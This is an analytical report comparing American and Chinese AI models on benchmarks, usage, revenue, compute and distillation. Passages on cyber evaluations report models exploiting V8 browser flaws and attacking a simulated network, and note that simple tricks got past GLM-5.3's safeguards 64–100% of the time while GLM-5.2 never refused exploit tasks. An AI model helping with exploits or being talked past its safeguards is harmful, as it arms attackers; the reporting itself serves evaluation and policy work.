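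*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. In an attack on a simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so completing the attack doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

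The other test used ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and gives partial credit for each stage. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, which makes K3 look about a third better. But these scores don't show that K3 never reached the most serious stage, running any code the attacker likes on the target, which is what worries governments most. The leading American models reached that stage for an average of 20 flaws. UK AISI and CAISI gave no lag in months and warned that K3's overall cyber rating was very uncertain because it depended on this one benchmark.

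GLM-5.3 came out a month later, and Anthropic found that the model could build complete exploits. One release can therefore substantially change the national lag in a subject, and an evaluation a few weeks old may already be wrong.

Testers usually allow each model the same number of tokens, although tokens from Chinese models cost much less. UK AISI calculated that an attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, and needs to succeed only once. The lag might be shorter if testers allowed equal spending instead, at least for tasks that the cheaper model can sometimes do. The price difference is much smaller when the American model is also cheap. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which has similar ability, and found that V4 Pro cost between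 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

### Gaps given as percentages

News reports often give the lead as a percentage, which is harder to interpret than a lag in months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. That figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese model had 1,464, and the difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the Chinese score.

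Arena points predict how often one model will beat another. A lead of 39 points implies the following chance that a voter prefers the American model:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39 / 400)) ≈ 56%

So people would choose the American model in about 56 votes out of 100. But the 2.7% is meaningless, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the same votes would have produced scores of 503 and 464, and the gap would have been 8.4%. The zero of CAISI's scale is also arbitrary, so the 58% lead that Stanford's method would give GPT-5.5 over V4 Pro would be just as meaningless.

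The Arena result is still a useful measure of which answers people like. A model can have a small lead on Arena and a large one in CAISI's tests because many everyday questions are easy enough for both it and its rival to answer well, and voters then choose on style or by chance.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) links the fall to GLM-5.2 and LiveBench, a set of tests scored from 0 to 100. If the 6% is a difference in LiveBench scores, it is more meaningful than Stanford's 2.7%, because a LiveBench score of zero means that a model got nothing right.

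Percentage gaps between benchmark scores shrink as models approach full marks. Suppose the leader scores 90 out of 100 and the follower scores 84.6, which is 6% lower. The follower makes 54% more mistakes, or 15.4 for every 10 by the leader.

In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. This may well be a later figure in Bloomberg's series, and a narrowing gap is plausible, since Chinese developers released several strong models over the summer. But the figure can't be compared with Stanford's 2.7%, which is on a different scale, so the three numbers can't be charted as a single trend.

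### Open, closed and unreleased models

Many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of comparing countries. Epoch AI likens its gap of eight points, or four months, to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. CAISI found that V4 Pro was at GPT-5's level when GPT-5.5 was at the frontier. So Epoch and CAISI seem to have found gaps of about the same size in ability, though Epoch called it four months and CAISI eight. Much of the difference in months comes from Epoch's lenient rule for ties.

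Estimates of the open–closed gap also disagree on whether it is closing. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI was three months and seven points, slightly less than the later one. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1, and had grown since. But UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months. Raschka also found shorter lags at release, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. These results can all be right, since some cover only hacking and some cover a single index, but together they give little reason to be confident about the trend.

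The open–closed lag can be used to estimate the Chinese lag only while Chinese developers lead in open weights, as they do now. Raschka puts the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But when Meta's Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, it was the leading open model, only 71 days behind by the same method. From that point on, the analysis of 17 benchmarks found nearly the same results for Chinese open models alone as for all open models, but before that it found a notably larger gap for the Chinese ones.

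Open–closed comparisons also leave out closed Chinese models, which could make China look weaker than it is. This hardly mattered in 2025, since Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max scored about the same on ECI as its best open model. It would matter more if Chinese developers began withholding their strongest models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. If access were restricted, foreign testers might unknowingly be measuring the lag of China's second-best models.

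American companies already have models that the public can't use, and Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the scores on the chart earlier in private. CAISI tested one such model, Mythos Preview, despite its limited release. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.2 trailed the best publicly available model in the test by 19 points and Mythos Preview by 36.

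Once a Chinese model catches up, the measured lag also depends on whether it is counted from the US model's first internal use or from its release. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at launch, it was a little over four months behind Mythos Preview's limited release and almost six months behind the version that Anthropic's staff had been using since 24 February. The longer figure is better for judging which country's laboratories are ahead in research. Neither date is ideal for judging how soon the rest of the world gets an ability, since most people couldn't use Mythos Preview on either date.

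Safeguards further widen the gap between having an ability and having access to it. CAISI and UK AISI turn off the outer layer of safeguards on American models before testing their hacking ability, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do, but the public uses the models with those safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never past those of the Claude models they tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude, sells a competing product, though CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit in ten test tasks. A criminal might therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one, and the American lead in ability would matter little to that user.

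### Longer and more realistic work

Most benchmarks consist of short, well-defined problems. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, comes closer to ordinary work by measuring time horizons on tasks that take people up to many hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. By its fit, the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months then means that the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

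2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That projection relies on limited data, since METR has tested Chinese models less often than American ones. When METR tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 in November 2025, the model had a horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months old. That single result implies a lag nearly twice Mozilla's estimate.

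The gap could be even larger in real jobs. If developers tune open models to public benchmarks, those models should lose some of their advantage on work that differs from the tests. Large American laboratories also have more business customers to learn from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects closed laboratories to use feedback from their users directly in reinforcement learning, which a developer that only publishes weights can't easily do. It expects open models to do well in repetitive automated tasks, where a cheap model that is good enough can be worth more to a company than a better one.

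## Whose AI is used more?

A model can trail the frontier by months and still have more users than the models ahead of it. Analysts measure how widely AI is deployed by users, tokens, revenue, downloads of open-weight models, the number of firms adopting it, or the number of machines such as robots. Chinese models lead in downloads and handle the most tokens on one popular marketplace, but American developers still earn far more.

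User counts are hard to interpret because each company chooses whether to count weekly or monthly users, and one person can use several apps. The counts also miss people who use a model inside another company's product. Airbnb's assistant for guests and hosts runs on Alibaba's Qwen and handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Those guests and hosts aren't Alibaba's customers and probably don't know they are using its model.

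### National token counts

Token counts measure activity more directly, and Chinese media report national totals. China's daily use passed 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, up more than 1,000-fold in just over two years, according to Jiang's *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (2026). By June it was above 500 trillion, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026).

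These totals don't fit well with the forecast in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026). Even if use had stayed at June's level, China would have used 92 quadrillion tokens in the second half of the year alone. Either the forecast is too low or the sources count different things.

The US has figures for individual companies but no matching national total. a16z's *State of AI* reports that OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software use its models, processed 8.6 trillion tokens a day in late 2025. That figure excludes ChatGPT and every other American developer, so it can't be compared with a total for all of China.

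### What OpenRouter's figures cover

Most comparisons of the two countries use data from OpenRouter, an American company that gives developers access to hundreds of competing models through one interface. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investment firm Wing, puts Chinese open-weight models at about 61% of all tokens on OpenRouter by May 2026.

*Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) had reported the same 61% figure three months earlier, for February. But *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund) says Chinese open models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's use in March to more than half by July. These accounts conflict if they all measure the same thing. The 61% was probably a share of the tokens going to the most popular models, because more recent reports count only those.

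Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in the week to 22 November. Those totals cover only the nine most-used models, six of them Chinese. The table compares them with OpenRouter's total for that week and includes figures for two earlier weeks that seem to be counted the same way. The September row comes from Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) and the October row from Chu (2026), *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*.

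| Week in 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61 (48%) | 22 (17%) | 44 (35%) |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 87 (50%) | 19 (11%) | 66 (39%) |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111 (53%) | 19 (9%) | 80 (38%) |

Chinese models had 85% of the tokens among the top nine in November. Their share of all tokens on OpenRouter was between 53% and 91%, depending on who made the models in the last column. So Chinese models do lead on this platform, and the 61% could be about right for November, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it. The lead is recent, since Chinese models averaged 13% of weekly tokens in 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*.

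OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) counts the tokens that models read and write, leaves out requests that customers keep private, and covers only traffic through OpenRouter. It warns that a token total is not a count of users, requests or spending. Despite these limits, Chu's article presents the October total as the number of tokens processed by "AI models worldwide", although by TechNode's figure China alone was using nearly three times that many in a single day in June.

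OpenRouter handled about 30 trillion tokens a day in November, which is 6% of the 500 trillion a day that China was using in June. Its share of the world's tokens must be smaller, and would be about 3% if the rest of the world uses as many tokens as China does.

The result is similar when measured by spending. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026, and Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* puts OpenRouter's fee at about 5% of customer spending, so customers were spending roughly $2.8 billion a year through the service. Anthropic alone took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to an October headline in Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. That is $67 billion at an annual rate, or 24 times the spending on all models sold through OpenRouter.

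Tokens also differ greatly in how much computation they require. An AI agent often sends the same long text to a model repeatedly, and the server can reuse its earlier processing. These cache reads made up about 90% of the tokens of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash in September, OpenRouter told Yicai Global, at a price of around 0.6 US cents per million. An updated version of the model topped the November ranking with 65 trillion tokens. If the same share and price applied, nine tenths of those tokens brought in only about $350,000 for the week. American models' totals include cache reads too, so removing them would lower both countries' totals, but by how much can't be determined from the rankings.

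CAISI has avoided part of this problem by counting requests instead of tokens. OpenRouter notes that the agency cited 97.5 million requests over four weeks as a measure of adoption. But a request can be anything from a one-line question to a step in a long programming job.

### Revenue

The order reverses when measured by revenue, even within OpenRouter. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026), the Chinese version of Yicai's November story, reports that writing code to a given design accounts for 16.2% of all spending on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of that money and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1%. The updated DeepSeek model received 5.2%, although it handled 31% of the platform's tokens across all tasks.

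Closed models bring in more direct revenue than open ones, as Kyle Chan (2026), a China researcher at Brookings, told a House committee in April. But some of the American advantage in revenue comes from higher prices. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that in January 2026 Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on Artificial Analysis' index. With equal use, GPT-5.2 would have earned four times as much. Revenue therefore understates how much people use Chinese models, but it measures the money developers have for chips and research.

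Sources disagree about whether the low Chinese prices can last. The US House's Homeland Security and China committees found that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised compute. In a survey cited by Yicai Global, the bank UBS found gross margins of 20–40% and no sign that developers were paying to boost adoption. Both can be true because gross margins usually exclude research and training costs, so a developer can make money on each token and still lose money overall, as many American developers have.

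### Downloads and adopting firms

An official of China's industry ministry said in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) that Chinese open models have passed 10 billion cumulative downloads worldwide. Luong adds that developers had published over 100,000 modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face by March, more than of any other model family. The modified versions are better evidence of use, because each took some work to make, while a download may lead to nothing. DoorDash told House investigators that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and some of those were presumably just trials. But a single download can also serve a company's customers for years.

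Figures on adoption by firms depend heavily on which firms are in the sample. American companies on OpenRouter sent about 58% of their tokens to Chinese models in July 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. Ramp, which tracks business spending, found that 6.1% of its customers that paid for AI in the same month paid for a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated.

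Companies that use a marketplace are the most likely to shop around on price, so the 58% is a poor guide to American business in general. One such company, the start-up Lindy, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June. Its chief executive expected to save millions of dollars within months, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI，OpenRouter平台占比一度达到46%*. Ramp's 6.1% errs in the opposite direction, because it misses companies that download a model and run it themselves.

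China's industry ministry says that more than 30% of manufacturers with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan use AI. This figure can't be compared with Ramp's because it covers only manufacturers, and "AI" here includes cameras that check products for defects as well as language models.

### An American firm, a Chinese model and a data centre in Virginia

Suppose an American firm downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on rented Nvidia chips in Virginia for its American customers. The table shows which country gets the credit under each measure. The last column shows who gets the credit if the firm instead buys access from the Chinese developer, which runs the model on its own chips in China.

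| What is counted | Runs its own copy in Virginia | Buys access from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the model | China | China |
| Ownership of the chips | US | China |
| Revenue | US (the cloud company) | China |
| Nationality of the users | US | US |
| Downloads | China | Neither |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Neither | China, if the firm goes through OpenRouter |

The Virginia case counts toward the United States if use is measured by chips, revenue or users, and toward China if it is measured by the model's origin or downloads. A chart of "AI use by country" could therefore place the firm in either country and still be accurate. OpenRouter's figures don't include the firm's tokens.

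The House committees' November report shows that such cases are common in large companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies told the committees they had not paid any Chinese developer. The committees concluded that much of this use "is hard to track", and IANS points out that spending figures reveal little about it.

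A model's origin can also be hard to see. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Anysphere sells Composer 2 under its own name, so a count of brands or revenue would treat it as American. The committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product, would make it possible to count this kind of use.

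Which measure matters depends on what one is worried about. The committees fear dependence, so they look at where models come from. They compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is strongest when a model is deeply integrated into a product. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one such model, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. However, a downloaded model keeps working even if its developer cuts off access to newer versions, so a company using it would fall behind gradually, which is a milder problem than losing a phone network.

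Running Qwen on chips in Virginia greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees accept. But it only partly protects against hidden influence and security flaws, because it doesn't change what the model learned in training.

### The argument that China is running a different race

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want AI to raise productivity across the economy, a goal he thinks is missed when the two countries are ranked by their best models. That goal, along with shortages of compute and capital, helps explain the Chinese industry's emphasis on efficiency and adoption. Chan concedes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if progress came down to compute and AGI. On his view, a six-month-old model cheap enough to put in every factory may do more for a country than a better one that few firms can afford. Axios'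 *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) makes a commercial version of this argument, that cheap Chinese models could turn the best American ones into expensive niche products.

Luong describes two feedback loops behind this strategy. In the digital loop, free models attract developers, whose improvements and adaptations attract more developers. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use cheap models and produce data about real work, which companies use to make better models and machines. US chip controls mainly affect the digital loop, by making frontier training harder. They have little effect on the physical loop, because a model that inspects parts on an assembly line doesn't need the newest chips.

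China has a large industrial base for such a loop to work in. It accounts for most of the world's industrial robot installations. Its industry ministry classes more than 56,000 factories as smart at the basic level and over 9,000 at the next level up, according to Xinhua. Only 15 are in the top class. Chan says the Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. But counts of factories and robots don't show how much AI is in them or how useful it is. Chan considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the world leaders in self-driving technology, and thinks American robotics firms have some of the best models but may struggle to match Chinese production.

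Neither loop is certain to work as described. When Airbnb runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba gets no data from the conversations, so the digital loop depends on what outside developers choose to publish. Factory data is scattered among thousands of companies with little reason to share it. Beijing has tried to change this by letting companies record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong says only that the advantages "may compound" and leaves open whether China chose its strategy or adapted to a shortage of chips.

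### How many tokens China's chips can produce

The main reply is that adoption needs compute too. Every answer takes chip time, so a country with fewer chips must serve fewer people, run smaller models or use less compute on each task. The table shows roughly how much the choice of model matters. It assumes two operations per active parameter for each token, 500 trillion tokens a day spread evenly over 24 hours, and chips running at 30% of their peak 8-bit rate. The last column uses ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for all Chinese firms at the end of 2025.

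| If one model processed every token | Active parameters | H100-equivalents needed | Share of China's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 310,000 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 960,000 | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.0 million | 72% |

Cache reads would lower these figures, perhaps by a lot, while busy hours and slow memory would raise them. Even so, China could easily have met June's demand with a small model, but using Kimi K3 would have left little compute for training. Demand had more than tripled in the three months before June. If it tripled again, China would need many more chips to meet it with Kimi K3. The United States has several times as much compute and could run a model of that size far more widely.

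Efficiency doesn't remove this difference, because American developers are cutting costs too. Roger Sheng of the research firm Gartner made this point about the OpenRouter rankings, as 陈 (2026) reported in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*. If both countries halve the compute needed per token, the one with more chips can still run more AI.

The compute limit matters less for some of the uses Chan and Luong have in mind. A small model that spots faulty parts uses little compute, so a chip shortage won't necessarily slow its spread through Chinese factories. China's chip supply doesn't limit use abroad either, since the firm in Virginia supplies its own chips. The limit is most serious for AI agents that work for hours on programming or research, where each task can take millions of tokens and the better models justify their cost.

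## Why does a tenfold lead in computing give only months in models?

The Institute for Progress puts American compute at 8 to 11 times China's, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only three to nine months. Converting the compute ratio into a length of time makes the two figures easier to compare.

### A compute ratio in years

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips triples every year. A rival with a third as much compute is then one year behind, and a rival with a ninth as much is two years behind. For a ratio of R to one:

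lag in years = ln R ÷ ln 3

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and expected about the same growth in 2026. At that pace, leads of 6, 8 and 11 to one equal 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2 years of growth.

These lags measure how long ago the American stock was as large as China's is now. The calculation assumes that the American stock has grown as fast as the world's, which is likely because American companies own most of the world's stock. The lags don't depend on China's growth, but a forecast of when China will reach today's American stock does. If the ratio is eight to one and China's stock also triples each year, China would need 1.9 years. If its stock only doubles each year, China would need three years, and the ratio would rise to 12 to one after the first year. Slower Chinese growth is plausible because, as Blablová and Rahman point out, US controls on chipmaking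 equipment make it more expensive for China to produce chips on a massive scale.

An eightfold lead in compute therefore corresponds to about 23 months, but the lead in models is only six months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October 2026, scores 162 on the ECI, and an American model first exceeded that score on 23 April, as a commenter noted in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). The difference of about 17 months needs explaining.

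### Diminishing returns and shared progress

Diminishing returns, a common explanation, can account for a small gap in scores but not for a short gap in months. Each further gain in ability takes several times more compute, so even a tenfold lead produces only a modest difference in scores. But if ability depended on compute alone, a Chinese developer with the compute that Americans had two years ago would build the model that Americans had two years ago. It would be two years behind however weak the returns, because they would have slowed the Americans just as much in the meantime.

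The lag in models becomes shorter than the lag in compute if both countries also benefit from progress that doesn't depend on their own chips, such as better algorithms. Suppose shared algorithms make the same compute *a* times as productive each year. The leader's effective compute then grows by a factor of 3*a* a year:

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln (3*a*)

An old CNAS projection had the cost of training a model of a given ability falling about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. If *a* is 4, an eightfold lead in compute gives a lag of ten months instead of 23. Four may be too high, because the CNAS figure includes falling hardware prices, which are already partly included in the tripling of the chip stock. To explain a six-month lag with shared algorithms alone, *a* would have to be about 21.

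### How well algorithms spread

The formula assumes that both countries have the same algorithms. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario had China three to six months behind through 2028, roughly shares this view. Its *Why America Wins* argues that everyone constantly takes everyone else's ideas by reading papers, querying rivals' models or hiring their staff. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, and that several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Still, even a company that learned exactly how a model was made on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

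Ideas also travel from China to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes American developers building products on Chinese open models. For this reason, Epoch AI doubts that copying helps companies with little compute much more than it helps rivals with more. Equal gains would leave a tenfold compute gap at tenfold, but they would still shorten the lag in months by reducing the compute needed to match the leader's older models.

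If copying spared Chinese companies much of their research, they should be able to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final training runs. MiniMax spends a larger share than OpenAI did, but Z.ai's share is only slightly larger than OpenAI's was, and Epoch AI considers the evidence inconclusive.

Some algorithms also help developers more when they have more compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a mixture-of-experts design that saves about 10% of the compute in a small training run but makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. When such an algorithm is published, the American laboratories gain more from it, so the lag should be longer than the formula gives.

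### Compute divided among companies

A national lead in compute does little for a country's best model if its chips are split among many companies. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on this to explain why five times the compute would give a lead of only months. It estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced chips, while OpenAI had 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China gathers 10% of the world's compute into one national project, and the leading American company has 15–20%. That company then has only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, which the first formula converts to a lead of between four and eight months.

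China hasn't centralised its chips nearly that much. Pilz and Khan estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic each have five times as much compute as ByteDance's Seed, a compute lead of 18 months, and 51 times as much as DeepSeek, a lead of more than three and a half years. Yet CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro only eight months behind. The scenario's lag was about right, but the division of compute that was supposed to produce it didn't happen.

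How laboratories divide their compute among uses explains more, because a final training run needs only a small share of a laboratory's chips. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with fewer production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make as many kinds or sell as widely. Likewise, a Chinese developer can put enough chips into one good model while falling far behind in everything else. However, it still has to run experiments to find out what to train.

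### Distillation

Distillation can spare a developer some of that work, because a model trained on an American model's outputs picks up abilities developed with someone else's compute. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes several cases, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model further. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models.

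The evidence for distillation on a much larger scale comes mainly from accusations. Anthropic says that four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from a Washington think tank, compiles the counts and warns that nobody has verified them independently. The last column assumes 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange, the range used in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

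| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

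Interconnects judges the Moonshot and MiniMax totals large enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. For comparison, the American open model Olmo 3 used a 20-billion-token dataset at one stage. Interconnects expects DeepSeek's share to have had a negligible effect, but Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. A small amount of data therefore doesn't rule out a useful gain.

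How much distillation helps depends on the subject. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the student models needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA's science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. But small students scored far below R1. On the AIME mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, a student with 32 billion parameters 73%, and one with 1.5 billion 29%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, averaged over many subjects, distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

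Reinforcement learning further limits distillation, because the model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, which also uses distillation, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point and attributes the real leaps in ability to the reinforcement learning that follows. A teacher model can still help at that stage by grading the student model's answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to do this, though according to Interconnects it is very unlikely that DeepSeek did so during a live training run.

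The formula roughly estimates how much distillation could matter. The table starts from an eightfold compute lead and adds one explanation at a time.

| What China benefits from | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Its own compute only | 23 |
| Shared algorithms as well, improving fourfold a year | 10 |
| Distillation as well, worth three times the compute | 5 |
| The same, but with distillation worth five times the compute | 2 |

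With a threefold gain, distillation halves the lag from ten months to five. But its share of the catch-up depends on the order of the steps. If distillation comes before shared algorithms, it cuts the lag from 23 months to 11 and looks like the main cause. The US official and those who disputed the official's claim could therefore be describing the same facts. A more useful measure is the lag without distillation, which is ten months on these assumptions.

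The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that without distillation, the US lead might be far longer than seven months. Its evidence is that Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months since early 2025, as they would if Chinese developers distilled each new American model and released their own soon afterwards. But a steady ratio of American to Chinese compute would also produce a steady lag, with or without distillation, and Epoch AI guesses that the ratio hasn't changed much.

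The timing also gives limited support to the official's claim. SCSP's approximate readings of the ECI show the gap shrinking from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November. The largest campaign Anthropic alleges, Alibaba's, ran from April to June 2026, long after the gap had narrowed. Earlier distillation may have contributed, since the American agencies date the practice from 2024, but SCSP cautions that the narrowing doesn't show what caused it.

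Anthropic thinks that ending distillation and closing loopholes in the chip controls could secure a lead of 12–24 months. If algorithms are still shared and improve fourfold a year, the US would need 12 times China's compute for a 12-month lead, which is slightly above the highest current estimate of its advantage. A 24-month lead would require 144 times China's compute. The upper end of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible only if algorithms spread less freely or AI begins to speed up American research much more than Chinese research.

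Distillation also ties China's progress to America's. tilmanr and Schaeffer (*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, 2026) separate what Chinese developers can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips and American models' answers used for distillation. If much of their ability comes from American models, slower American progress would slow them too, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026) expect.

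### Tests that make the lag look short

Part of the missing year and a half may come from how the models are tested. Open models trail by 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. The table gives a ten-month lag with no distillation, so if the private benchmarks are more accurate, shared algorithms could explain nearly everything.

A change to the Artificial Analysis index in late October had a similar effect. The new version added real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. Qi Ruifeng (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth on the old version to 12th on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Newer American releases account for some of that fall. Qi, who runs an AI company, thinks the harder tests exposed a gap that older benchmarks had missed.

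### From compute to research speed

More compute also lets a laboratory run more experiments, so an advantage in compute should make its research faster. Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The gain is smaller than the ratio because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If speed rises as a power of compute, these two figures imply an exponent of about 0.5:

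research speed ratio = (compute ratio)^0.5

With an exponent of 1, doubling the compute would double the speed, and with an exponent of 0, extra compute would make no difference. The table shows how much the result depends on the exponent and on which companies are compared. The fivefold and 51-fold ratios compare the compute of OpenAI or Anthropic with that of Seed and DeepSeek, respectively.

| Compute ratio | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.7 |
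|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 51 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 16 |

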